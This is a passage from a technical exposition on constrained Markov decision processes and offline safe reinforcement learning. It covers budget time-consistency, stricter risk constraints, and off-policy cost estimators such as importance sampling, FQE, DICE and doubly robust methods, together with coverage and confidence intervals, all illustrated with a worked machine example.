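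They propose requiring $J_c \le d$ separately from every start where some policy can achieve it. If all starts are of this kind, any policy that meets the separate limits also meets the average limit, but a policy can meet the average limit and still exceed $d$ from some starts. They also claim, under convexity assumptions, that the best reward under the separate limits is at least as high as under the average limit. When every start is feasible, it cannot be higher, because every policy allowed under the separate limits is also allowed under the average limit.

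Because feasibility depends on the mix of starts, a change in that mix can also make a feasible policy exceed the budget. If the dangerous start in the example becomes twice as common, the expected cost of the same policy rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

### Restating the problem midway

A policy that is optimal at the start may not be optimal when the same constrained problem is posed again later. Moshe Haviv gave the standard example in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through the calculation. The example uses long-run averages instead of discounted sums.

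Suppose a process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, averaged over runs. Half of the runs enter a region with no reward, where they spend 20% of their time in bad states under any policy. The other half reach a state with a choice between two actions. Action $a$ earns 10 per step and leads to few bad states, while action $b$ earns 20 per step and leads to bad states 10% of the time. Choosing $b$ gives an average of $0.5 \times (0.2 + 0.1) = 15\%$, which is over the limit, so the best feasible policy chooses $a$. But someone who solves the problem again from the choice state, with the same limit, would pick $b$, since 10% is below 12.5%.

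The same thing happens with a discounted budget. Suppose a check before the first step finds a fault in half of all machines, and faulty machines have an expected discounted cost of 0.8 at any speed. The average stays within the budget of 0.5 only if the sound machines cost at most 0.2, so they can run fast at most 20% of the time. An owner who applied the same budget to one sound machine alone would run it fast half the time.

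Chong and colleagues reply that the original plan is still optimal for a problem with an adjusted limit. In Haviv's example, the unlucky runs use so much of the allowance that only 5% remains when the choice is made, and $a$ is the correct choice under that limit.

Their example shows a more worrying effect. A person must limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30%. Someone who doesn't win the lottery and lives carefully is broke 20% of the time. The chance of winning is tiny, so the winner's behaviour hardly affects the average. If one person in a hundred wins and is then broke all the time, the average rises only to 20.8%. When a win is unlikely enough, the best plan is for the winner to squander everything. A safety budget has the same weakness. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and costs of at most 1 per step, a starting state that occurs in 1% of runs can add at most 0.1 to the expected cost,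 however badly the policy behaves there.

Haviv proposes requiring every run to respect the limit, except for a set of runs with probability zero. Chong and colleagues point out that no policy can then solve his own example, because half of the runs are bound to exceed 12.5%. They suggest limiting only what a decision can affect and leaving out the region that the process enters by chance, which makes action $b$ the right choice. Whether this is acceptable depends on the purpose of the limit. If a regulator has capped total harm, unavoidable harm counts toward the cap, and ignoring it would take the total to 15%.

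*Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) makes the related point that time consistency depends on which family of later problems one has in mind. A planner can choose this family deliberately by giving each possible next state its own allowance. For an expected discounted budget, an allowance $b$ in state $s$ must satisfy

$$c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{s'} \le b,$$

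where $b_{s'}$ is the allowance the planner sets for next state $s'$. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, use this idea for a wider class of risk measures. The state then includes the current allowance, and the plan remains optimal for each later problem with its own allowance.

Brahmanage and Kumar note that subtracting the cost incurred so far from the budget does not work when outcomes are random. Suppose an action has no immediate cost and leads with equal probability to a bad state, where the lowest achievable cost is 0.8, or a good state, where it is 0. The expected discounted cost can be as low as $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$, which is within the budget of 0.5. But the remaining budget, rescaled for one step, is $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56, in both states. This is below the 0.8 needed in the bad state, so the policy has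 no permitted action there. Unequal allowances, such as 0.8 for the bad state and 0.31 for the good one, avoid the problem.

### Stricter constraints

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes expected cumulative constraints as the most common kind and constraints on every step as the strictest. The table compares several kinds of constraint for the policy whose runs have zero cost 95% of the time and a cost of 10 otherwise, where $C$ is the discounted cost of one run.

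| Constraint | Requirement | Does the policy pass? | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average of $C$ is at most 0.5 | Yes | Only the current state, and a linear program |
| Chance constraint | $C$ exceeds 0.5 in at most 5% of runs | Yes | In general, a record of the cost so far |
| Conditional value at risk | Average of $C$ over the worst 5% of runs is at most 0.5 | No, it is 10 | In general, a record of the cost so far, and a choice of tail |
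| Limit on every run | $C$ is at most 0.5 with probability 1 | No | A record of the cost so far, and a policy that can always stay within the limit |
| Limit on every step | Each step costs at most 0.5 | No | A way to avoid states with no safe action left |
| Zero cost | Average of $C$ is 0 | No | A policy that never causes any cost |

A chance constraint limits how often runs exceed a threshold but not by how much. The policy would still pass if its bad runs cost 1,000 instead of 10. Conditional value at risk, which Chow and Pavone call average value at risk, accounts for the size of these costs by averaging over the worst runs. The designer has to choose what fraction of runs to average over, as well as the limit. For the same policy, the average is 10 over the worst 5% of runs but 5 over the worst 10%.

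An expected discounted budget can approximate a chance constraint over a short period. If every harm costs 1, the chance of any harm in $H$ steps is at most the expected number of harms, which is at most $J_c/\gamma^{H-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10 steps, a budget of 0.05 keeps the chance below 5.5%. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 steps, the bound is about 175 times the budget, which makes it useless. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) gives what it calls a heuristic argument for the approximation when $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the horizon is short.

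A limit on risk can itself lead a planner to take avoidable losses. Chow and Pavone describe a planner who has an equal chance of losing 0 or 10 at the first stage and must keep the variance of the total loss below 25. Losing a further 10 in either case gives totals of 10 and 20, whose variance is exactly 25. The planner therefore meets the limit by losing 20 instead of 10 at the second stage after losing nothing at the first, so that the total is always 20.

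They also show that conditional value at risk can be inconsistent over time. Suppose that a coin toss leads to one of two states, and that the average cost over the worst two thirds of outcomes must be at most 0. In one state, the cost is 10, −10 or −10 with equal probability, and in the other it is always 0. The average over the worst two thirds is 0 in each state, but it is 2.5 before the toss, because the worst two thirds of all the outcomes then include the 10 but neither −10. The plan therefore exceeds the limit before the toss, even though it will meet the limit in whichever state follows.

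To enforce a cost limit on every run, a policy needs to track how much of the budget it has used. Under such a limit, after its seven slow steps at the start, the two-speed machine could run fast only when the remaining budget covered another breakage. Its reward would be at most 14.8, compared with 15 under the expected budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* describes the method Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget to the state to try to meet such limits.

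Some researchers also require the running total to stay within the budget throughout a run. If costs are never negative, this adds nothing to a limit on the final total, because the running total can only rise, with or without discounting. The requirement is useful when costs can be negative, for instance when a battery drains and recharges and must never run flat.

To satisfy a constraint at every step, a policy must avoid states that make a later violation inevitable. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 5 metres from an obstacle, has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* therefore defines a state as feasible only if some policy can satisfy the constraint at every future step from there.

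A budget of zero closes all four of the gaps described above. If costs are never negative and their average is zero, the probability of a cost at any step is zero, so neither the discount factor nor the starting probabilities can hide harm. The constraint also stays the same throughout a run, because the remaining budget is always zero. Wang and Zhang adopt this constraint and aim to learn which states allow a policy to avoid harm indefinitely. But if some harm is unavoidable, no policy is feasible. Even when a feasible policy exists, it may earn much less. The machine, for example, would always have to run slow, for a reward of 10 instead of 15. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly criticizes FISOR, a method with hard constraints, because its policies are safe but earn low rewards.

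### When an average is enough

The strongest mathematical argument for the expected discounted form is that it is linear in the occupancy measure, which makes linear programming possible. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that for the other general types of constraint he considers, finding a feasible policy remains NP-hard even when the policy may randomise.

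McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a policy with at least as much reward as the best feasible policy, while exceeding each budget by no more than a chosen error $\epsilon$. For a chance constraint, the probability of an overrun may also exceed its limit by up to $\epsilon$. The algorithm stores an artificial budget in the state and rounds it to a limited number of values. It handles expectation constraints, chance constraints, constraints that must hold on every run, and combinations of these, provided that the number of constraints is fixed and the dynamics are known.

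An average also suits some harms better than others. Fuel use, tyre wear and minor delays add up, and the operator of a large fleet will see an average cost close to the expected one. Suppose that 1,000 independent runs each have a 5% chance of costing 10. The average cost per run will usually be between 0.36 and 0.64, so a budget of 0.5 describes the fleet's actual cost fairly well. An average suits medical treatment less well, because a patient receives only one course of treatment and other patients' good results do not compensate for a fatal error. Averages are also less reassuring when the same storm or software fault can affect every run at once, because the runs are then not independent.

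Ma and colleagues argue that a meaningful safety threshold should apply to each starting state. This is convincing for collisions, where a designer can often tell a dangerous start from a safe one. For fuel, a threshold for each start would rule out sensible trade-offs between short and long journeys. A designer can use an average budget for fuel and a separate, stricter constraint on collisions.

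### Who chooses the cost and the budget?

The mathematics takes the cost function $c$ and the budget $d$ as given, but in practice someone has to choose them, and their meaning depends on the discount factor and the starting distribution. A limit of 20 dangerous actions in 1,000 steps becomes a budget of about 2.0 at $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 0.2 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A regulator can reasonably be asked to judge the original limit. An engineer who then changes $\gamma$ to make training easier, without recalculating $d$ from that limit, has changed the safety standard.

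The Lagrange multiplier can help with the choice of $d$ because it shows how much expected discounted reward would be lost by lowering $d$ slightly. It doesn't show whether the extra safety is worth that loss, and whoever collects the reward should not make that judgement alone.

Choosing the cost function also requires judgement. If every collision has a cost of 1, one that scratches a vessel counts as much as one that sinks it. In the paper on behaviour regularisation, the function that marks violations equals 25 for any state with a positive cost, however small or large that cost is. This is reasonable if all violations are forbidden, but it doesn't distinguish the worse of two unavoidable violations. Adding several harms together in one cost also allows the policy to cause more of one harm in exchange for less of another.

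The budget doesn't protect against a harm that the cost function omits, and it can make that harm more common. Suppose the machine has a third setting that also earns 2 per step and never causes a breakage, but leaks fumes that aren't included in the cost. Without a budget, this setting and fast both earn 20. With a budget of 0.5 on breakages, always using the third setting is optimal, with a recorded cost of 0 and a leak at every step. This policy remains optimal if the budget is lowered to zero, and the multiplier is zero, so the leak can't be detected from either one.

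If someone notices the fumes later, they can add a second cost with its own budget. But they can compute that cost from the log only if it includes measurements of the fumes or of something that determines them.

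## What can logged data reveal about an untried policy's cost?

The direct way to measure a policy's expected discounted cost $J_c(\pi)$ is to run the policy many times and average the discounted cost of the runs. The offline setting doesn't allow this, so an analyst must estimate $J_c(\pi)$ from data logged while other policies were running. This is called off-policy evaluation, and the same methods estimate expected reward.

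The average cost in the log describes the behaviour policy, so an estimator for an untried policy has to correct for the difference between the two policies. Suppose that two of the 20 fast steps in the machine's log caused a breakage. Two breakages in 200 steps is 0.01 per step, so the behaviour policy's expected discounted cost is 0.1. The even mixture runs fast half the time, which is five times as often as the behaviour policy, so its true cost is 0.5.

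### Reweighting whole runs

Importance sampling gives each logged run a weight according to how much more or less likely the new policy $\pi$ was to produce it than the behaviour policy $\pi_b$. The probability of a run is a product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and the action probabilities. Only the action probabilities differ between the two policies, so everything else cancels in the ratio, and the analyst doesn't need to know the dynamics. For $n$ logged runs of $H$ steps, the estimate is

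$$\hat J_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho^{(i)} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t c^{(i)}_t, \qquad \rho^{(i)} = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a^{(i)}_t \mid s^{(i)}_t)}{\pi_b(a^{(i)}_t \mid s^{(i)}_t)}.$$

If $\pi_b$'s action probabilities are known and are positive for every action that $\pi$ might take, this estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over all the logs $\pi_b$ could have produced equals the true expected cost of the first $H$ steps. It omits later costs, which total at most $\gamma^H c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

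The weighted estimate is right on average but can be far off on a single log. In the machine example, a fast step has a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and a slow step a weight of $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56. The average weight is 1. The average squared weight, or second moment, reflects how widely the weights vary, and for one step it is $0.1 \times 25 + 0.9 \times 0.31$, or about 2.8. Over ten steps the weights multiply, and so do their second moments, which gives about 27,000. The average weight of $n$ runs then has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{27{,}000/n}$. Reducing that deviation to 1, which is still as large as the average itself, takes about 27,000 ten-step runs, and the machine's log contains 20.

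In about 93% of ten-step runs, the behaviour policy chooses fast at most twice, and the weight is below 0.23. A run with five fast steps, which is typical of the even mixture, has a weight of 165 but occurs only about once in 670 logged runs. A log of 20 runs will probably contain no such run, and the estimated cost will usually be too low. Rare estimates that are far too high balance the low ones on average. Underestimates are dangerous because they can make a policy that exceeds the safety budget appear to meet it.

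The curse in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) is this exponential growth of the variance with the length of a run. Two standard changes reduce this growth but do not eliminate it. One multiplies the cost at step $t$ only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot have affected that cost. The other divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This second change introduces a bias. For example, with a single logged run, the weight cancels and the estimate is that run's cost, whatever the new policy is. The bias disappears as the log grows, and Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the version with both changes as the most practical in this family of estimators.

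A further difficulty is that an analyst who doesn't have the behaviour policy's probabilities must estimate them from the log. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true probabilities and reports more accurate importance sampling than an earlier benchmark, DOPE, which estimated them. An online shop can record the probability of each choice its software makes, but the probabilities behind a ship captain's choices have to be estimated.

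### Fitting the future cost

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which Le and colleagues introduced for checking constraints, uses regression instead of weights. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The method starts from any initial guess $Q_0$. In round $k$, it computes a target for every record,

$$y_i = c_i + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s'_i)\, Q_{k-1}(s'_i, a'),$$

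which is the recorded cost plus the discounted previous estimate for the next state. It then fits a function $Q_k$ that predicts these targets from the recorded states and actions. After $K$ rounds, the average of $Q_K$ over starting states and the actions that $\pi$ takes there is the estimate of $J_c(\pi)$.

For the machine, starting from $Q_0 = 0$, the first round estimates a cost of 0.1 for fast and 0 for slow, which averages 0.05 for the even mixture. The second round adds 0.9 times that average to each action's immediate cost, giving 0.145 and 0.045. The average rises to about 0.33 after ten rounds and 0.497 after 50, and converges to the correct 0.5, so stopping early would make the policy look safer than it is.

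Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) can estimate a new policy's cost without knowing how likely the logging policy was to choose each action, and without a logged run that resembles a whole run of the new policy. If some logged ships sailed from A to B and others from B to C, FQE can combine the two legs to estimate the cost of a voyage from A to C.

Its typical error is bias, because the chosen family of functions may be unable to represent the true costs and each round passes its errors on to the next. Le and colleagues' bound on the total error grows when the functions fit poorly, when the log poorly matches the states and actions that policies may reach, and when the method runs for few rounds. The factor in front of the fitting error is about 30 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. These are worst cases, but Le and colleagues note that the part of the error due to the choice of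 functions cannot generally be estimated. Jiang and Li raise the same problem with regression estimators in general, and argue that every assumption made during evaluation lowers the credibility of the result.

### Estimating the ratio of occupancy measures

It is also possible to keep the weights but apply them to single steps instead of whole runs. Let $\nu_D(s,a)$ be the share of a state-action pair in the distribution that the log samples, and $\nu_\pi(s,a)$ its share in the occupancy measure of $\pi$. Then

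$$J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)\big], \qquad w(s,a) = \frac{\nu_\pi(s,a)}{\nu_D(s,a)},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over the log's distribution. Nothing is multiplied over time.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the gain with states arranged in a circle. The behaviour policy moves clockwise with probability $p$, and the new policy moves anticlockwise with the same probability. Each policy spends equal time in every state, so the ratio for a state-action pair is the ratio of action probabilities. With $p = 0.9$, the second moment of this ratio is about 8, while the product of the ratios over ten steps has a second moment above a billion.

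The machine has only one state, so its occupancy ratios are again 5 and 0.56, with a second moment of 2.8. A common measure of what such weights cost is the effective sample size, which *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) reports beside its estimates:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the machine it is $200/2.8$, or about 72, so the 200 logged steps are as informative as about 72 steps of a test run. This figure is too high for breakages, because they all occur in the steps with the large weight. The log's estimate of $J_c$ has a standard deviation of about 0.35, compared with 0.15 for a 200-step test run, so a test run of 38 steps would be as precise as the log.

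With more than one state, the ratio is unknown, because it depends on where the new policy would go. DualDICE, from Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, estimates it without the behaviour policy's probabilities. The name comes from "distribution correction estimation", and later relatives make up the DICE family. The method starts from the problem

$$\min_x\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[x(s,a)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\nu_\pi}\big[x(s,a)\big].$$

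Each pair contributes $\tfrac12 \nu_D x^2 - \nu_\pi x$, which is lowest at the required ratio, $x = \nu_\pi/\nu_D$. For a fast step, the contribution is $\tfrac12(0.1)x^2 - 0.5x$, which is lowest at $x = 5$.

The last term is hard to estimate because it is an average over a policy that nobody has run. Nachum and colleagues avoid this by writing $x(s,a)$ as $g(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(s',a')]$ for another function $g$, where $s'$ is the next state and $\pi$ picks $a'$. In the discounted sum along a run, the part subtracted at each step cancels the part added at the next, leaving only $g$ at the first step. The last term becomes $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[g(s_0,a_0)]$, which requires only starting states and the new policy's actions in them.

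The square of $x$ contains an average over next states, but the log usually has only one next state for each record, and squaring a single noisy value gives a biased estimate. Nachum and colleagues therefore replace $\tfrac12 x^2$ with the maximum of $x\zeta - \tfrac12\zeta^2$ over a second function $\zeta$, which equals the occupancy ratio at the solution. The optimisation is harder because it must minimise over $g$ while maximising over $\zeta$. A poorly fitted occupancy ratio gives a stable but wrong estimate, unlike trajectory weights, which are noisy but unbiased.

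### Combining weights with a fitted estimate

Doubly robust estimators start from a fitted $\hat Q$ and use weighted records to correct its errors. Jiang and Li's version works backwards from the end of each run:

$$\hat V_t = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\hat Q(s_t,a) + \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big(c_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

with $\hat V_H = 0$. The average of $\hat V_0$ over the runs is the estimate.

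If a manual wrongly lists the breakage rate of fast as 0.08, the predicted rate for the even mixture over one step of the machine is 0.04. The 20 fast records contain two breakages, 0.4 more than the predicted 1.6, so the correction is $5 \times 0.4/200 = 0.01$, which restores the correct rate of 0.05. If the manual had listed the correct rate of 0.1, the prediction would have matched the two breakages, and the correction would have been zero even with the wrong weights. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) provides the same kind of protection when using occupancy ratios, with an estimate that is accurate if either the ratio or the fitted value is.

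Even a perfect $\hat Q$ removes only the variance that comes from the choice of actions. The weights still multiply the noise from chance breakages and random transitions. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking* warns that if no logged action matches the new policy, the correction vanishes and the estimate comes entirely from the model. Jiang and Li also require that the policy be designed without the records used to evaluate it, so a policy optimised on the whole log violates their condition.

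### Coverage

All these methods require coverage, which means that the log contains what the new policy would do. Formally, this usually means that every state-action pair that $\pi$ visits has a positive probability of appearing in the log. The concentrability coefficient measures the degree of coverage by comparing how often $\pi$ visits each pair with how often the pair appears in the log, and taking the largest ratio. It is 5 for the even mixture and 10 for always fast.

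If the behaviour policy had always run the machine slow, the log would contain 200 slow steps without a breakage. Any breakage probability $p$ for fast, from 0 to 1, would fit this log equally well, and adding more slow steps would not change that. The expected discounted cost of the even mixture is $5p$, so it could be anything from 0 to 5, a maximum of ten times the budget.

The methods fail differently on this log. Importance sampling estimates the cost as 0 because every recorded cost is 0, and an analyst who sees only this estimate might well approve the policy. Tabular FQE never updates the entry for fast, so its estimate depends on the initial guess. FQE with a neural network would extrapolate arbitrarily from slow. DualDICE's objective for fast becomes $-0.5x$, which has no minimum.

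To learn more, the analyst must add an assumption from outside the log, such as a manufacturer's upper limit on the breakage rate, or a law relating breakages to speed together with records from several lower speeds. The resulting estimate is only as reliable as that assumption. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) points out that full coverage may not hold and often cannot be verified. A log can also miss important state-action pairs by chance, even if the behaviour policy would eventually have visited them. The recorded state must also include whatever influenced both the logged actions and their outcomes, since hidden causes would distort the comparison.

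*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that evaluating a policy requires data only on the states and actions that policy reaches, which makes evaluation easier than finding the best policy. The log without fast steps is therefore enough to evaluate the always-slow policy, but not the policies that would earn more.

### How the estimators compare

Le and colleagues tested how well FQE estimates constraint costs in two tasks. In one, an agent crosses a frozen lake on an 8-by-8 grid and incurs a cost when it steps into a hole. The other uses their simulated racing car, which is controlled from raw pixels. For one policy in each task, they compared FQE with step-wise importance sampling and two doubly robust estimators on random subsets of 10% to 100% of the log, with 30 trials each. On the lake, FQE did about as well as the doubly robust methods and approached the true cost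 as the subset grew. On the car, it was clearly more accurate than all the other methods. This evidence is limited because FQE's inventors ran the comparison and tested only two policies, but few later comparisons test costs at all.

Voloshin and colleagues, who include all three inventors of FQE, then tested 33 estimators in eight simulated environments and found that none was consistently best. FQE came within 10% of the best estimator in 23.7% of conditions, a doubly robust hybrid built on it in 30.0%, and the best form of importance sampling in 4.7%. Hybrids were often less accurate than regression alone when the environment was random or the behaviour policy had to be estimated. Compared with a baseline of short runs and similar policies, longer runs made errors about 10 times larger, and a comparable increase in the mismatch between the policies made them about 100 times larger. In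 Enduro, an Atari driving game with runs of 1,000 steps, no regression method convincingly beat the plain average of the logged returns.

The order can reverse on very small logs. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yu, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested six standard estimators on 6,700 pairs of logs and policies, in problems small enough to compute the true values exactly. Some logs contained only four runs. The table gives average absolute error in units of reward, and these units differ between columns.

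| Estimator | Grid navigation | Tumour treatment | Vehicle dispatch | Sepsis treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted step-wise importance sampling | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| FQE | 0.98 | 2.33 | 13.25 | 0.47 |
| Occupancy weighting with a table | 0.98 | 2.29 | 13.07 | 0.46 |
| Fitted model of the dynamics | 0.95 | 1.69 | 1.37 | 0.21 |
| Blend of several estimators | 0.99 | 2.28 | 13.20 | 0.48 |
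| Fitted model corrected by importance sampling | 0.99 | 2.08 | 8.58 | 0.36 |
| InCOPE, trained for the one domain | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

Among the standard methods, importance sampling has the lowest error in three domains and the highest in the fourth. In vehicle dispatch, FQE's error is 23 times that of importance sampling. A plausible reason is that small logs leave most entries of a table empty. Voloshin and colleagues had recommended FQE for limited data, so an analyst can't safely assume that either ranking will hold for a new problem.

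InCOPE, the method Yu and colleagues propose, has the lowest error throughout. It is a neural network trained on thousands of artificial decision problems with known answers, and it fills gaps in the log with what was typical of those problems. This is an assumption from outside the log, and it strongly affects the estimates. When Yu and colleagues retrained the network without any logged observations, its error in grid navigation rose only from 0.79 to 0.81, which suggests that the log contributed little there. In tumour treatment, the same change raised the error from 0.68 to 1.13. When they replaced the rewards in the artificial tumour problems with random ones, the error rose from 0.66 to 3.83. The method is attractive if the real problem resembles the artificial ones, but the log may be too small to check whether it does.

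DICE methods have had disappointing results outside the papers that proposed them. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) left DICE variants out of a comparison because they performed unsatisfactorily in preliminary tests. On two sepsis benchmarks, *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) found that the error came mostly from variance for ordinary importance sampling and mostly from bias for two DICE methods, with results that depended heavily on the random seed. But those benchmarks have a fixed number of steps, whereas DICE methods are designed for discounted problems of indefinite length. The budgets considered here are of that kind, so the evidence against using DICE for them is weaker than it first appears.

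Regression has done better on robots. *RoboFQE* (2026) adapts FQE to robots that act on camera images and tests it on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. On the longest tasks, its relative error stayed below 6%, while three learned simulators of the robot's world were each off by more than 50%. One of those simulators still ranked policies well on the shorter tasks, although its value estimates were much less accurate than *RoboFQE*'s.

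Many users of off-policy evaluation only want to pick the best of several policies, and *DT²* (2026) argues that FQE's biases tend to cancel when comparing two policies. A budget check compares one policy's estimated cost with a fixed limit, so there is no second bias to cancel the first. If two policies have estimated costs of 0.3 and 0.4 and true costs of 0.6 and 0.8, the estimates rank them correctly but put both under a budget of 0.5, when both are over it.

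The analyst must also choose the estimator's settings, such as network size, without a test run to show which ones work. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) uses logged data alone to choose among 60 fitted versions of FQE for a simulated hopping robot. Its weighted method had lower errors than an unweighted version and two rival methods, whether it used 3,200 or 51,200 validation records.

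Apart from the tests by Le and colleagues, these comparisons test how well methods estimate rewards. Accident costs are harder to estimate in one respect, because they are zero at almost every step. Voloshin and colleagues found that methods with cumulative weights are sensitive to sparse rewards.

### How wide is the uncertainty?

A single estimate of 0.5 doesn't show how far the true cost might be from it. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of possible logs. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists four ways to build one for off-policy evaluation: concentration inequalities, normal approximation, the bootstrap and empirical likelihood.

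Concentration inequalities hold for any distribution within a known range, so the intervals they give are safe but wide. Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Li use as their example, gives a margin of $b\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ for $n$ independent values with a range of $b$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. For the machine's 200 weighted costs, which lie between 0 and 5, the margin on $J_c$ is ±4.8. If the weights were multiplied over ten steps, $b$ would be in the millions.

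Jiang and Li observe that practitioners usually prefer normal approximations because strict intervals are too pessimistic. For the machine, with two breakages in 20 fast steps, the normal approximation gives an interval from −0.16 to 1.16. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is too low. An exact calculation, which assumes a fixed breakage probability, gives 0.06 to 1.58. The budget of 0.5 lies well inside this interval, so the log isn't enough to determine whether the even mixture is feasible.

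A bootstrap generates many artificial logs, repeats the estimate on each and builds an interval from the spread of the results. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates these logs from a model fitted to the original log. All the intervals it tested became much wider when the new policy differed from the behaviour policy, especially for small logs. Its own intervals were substantially shorter than those of two other bootstraps, with coverage accuracy that the paper calls acceptable. Coverage is how often an interval contains the true value, and a short interval that misses it too often is worse than a long one. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to build intervals from real and synthetic data together, which again brings in information from outside the log.

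The approximate methods can fail completely when costs are rare. With a true breakage rate of 0.1, about 12% of logs with 20 fast steps contain no breakage. For these logs, the estimated cost and its estimated variance are both 0, so the normal approximation gives an interval from 0 to 0. A bootstrap gives the same interval because it resamples records that contain no breakage. The exact interval for the same logs extends to 0.84.

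## Why is a budget harder to keep when the policy cannot be run first?

Off-policy evaluation evaluates a policy that has already been chosen. A learning algorithm also has to choose the policy, by searching for the highest estimated reward among all policies whose estimated cost is within the budget. This search tends to select policies whose cost is underestimated from the log. An online learner can make the same mistake, but it corrects the error after running the policy and measuring the real cost, which an offline learner cannot do before deployment.

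### What running a policy provides

An online learner can run its new policy to measure the cost directly, correct the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, collect data from the states and actions the policy visits, choose settings, and decide when to stop. An offline learner can get only some of this information from logged data.

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) points out that constrained learning methods usually measure cost by running the current policy. If the machine's owner runs the always-fast policy for 200 steps, the machine will break about 20 times, while a policy exactly at the budget would cause about 10 breakages. The always-fast policy has about a 1% chance of causing 10 or fewer, so the trial almost always shows that it is over budget. With only the log, the owner has to estimate the cost off-policy, and that estimate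 is reliable only for policies that resemble the behaviour policy.

The estimated cost also determines how the Lagrange multiplier changes. Suppose the 20 fast steps in the log contain one breakage instead of the expected two. The estimated cost of always fast is then 0.5, which equals the budget, so there is no overrun and the update rule leaves $\lambda$ at 0. With the true costs, the same rule raised $\lambda$ to 10 within 20 rounds.

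Even online learners have this problem if they set the multiplier $\lambda$ from an estimate of the cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) calls bias in the cost estimate "doubly important" when the estimate both guides the policy and sets $\lambda$. In its experiments, this bias was enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies, and standard corrections did not help. Adjusting $\lambda$ using the real cost of each training episode worked well, as long as the adjustments were slow enough. An offline learner cannot use this solution because it does not run training episodes.

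A multiplier learned offline can also be far from the one needed in practice. On the simulated task BallCircle, *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) reports a multiplier of about 1,500 from an offline algorithm, while an online algorithm needed only about 0.65. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the lack of interaction doesn't explain the whole gap. One plausible cause is that the multiplier keeps rising while the estimated cost is over budget. If the offline algorithm must also stay close to the logged data, it may be unable to bring that cost down, however large the multiplier becomes. Lee and colleagues add that many constrained algorithms train the policy, the value estimates and the multiplier at the same time, which is unstable even when there is enough data.

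New data is the hardest thing to replace when the policy cannot be run. If an online learner underestimates the cost of an action, the action looks attractive, so the policy takes it, and the learner observes the real cost and raises its estimate. An offline learner can't correct its estimate this way, because more training on the same 20 fast steps in the log adds no new observations.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) used 57 Atari games to isolate the effect of this feedback. They trained two copies of the same program on the same data in the same order, but only one, the active copy, chose the moves that produced the data. The passive copy generally failed to learn from data that was good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different moves in more than 75% of states on average.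 In about 12 of the games, the passive copy strongly overestimated some of its future scores, and the error grew during training.

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the passive copy does worse mainly because its neural network extrapolates wrongly to actions that are rare in the data. They also tested another possible cause, which is that errors could compound because these programs use their own estimates as targets for later estimates. When they gave the passive copy the active copy's targets, the overestimation disappeared, but most of the gap in performance remained. Consistent with their conclusion, the passive copy did better, relative to the active one, when the active copy moved more randomly and so recorded more of the alternatives.

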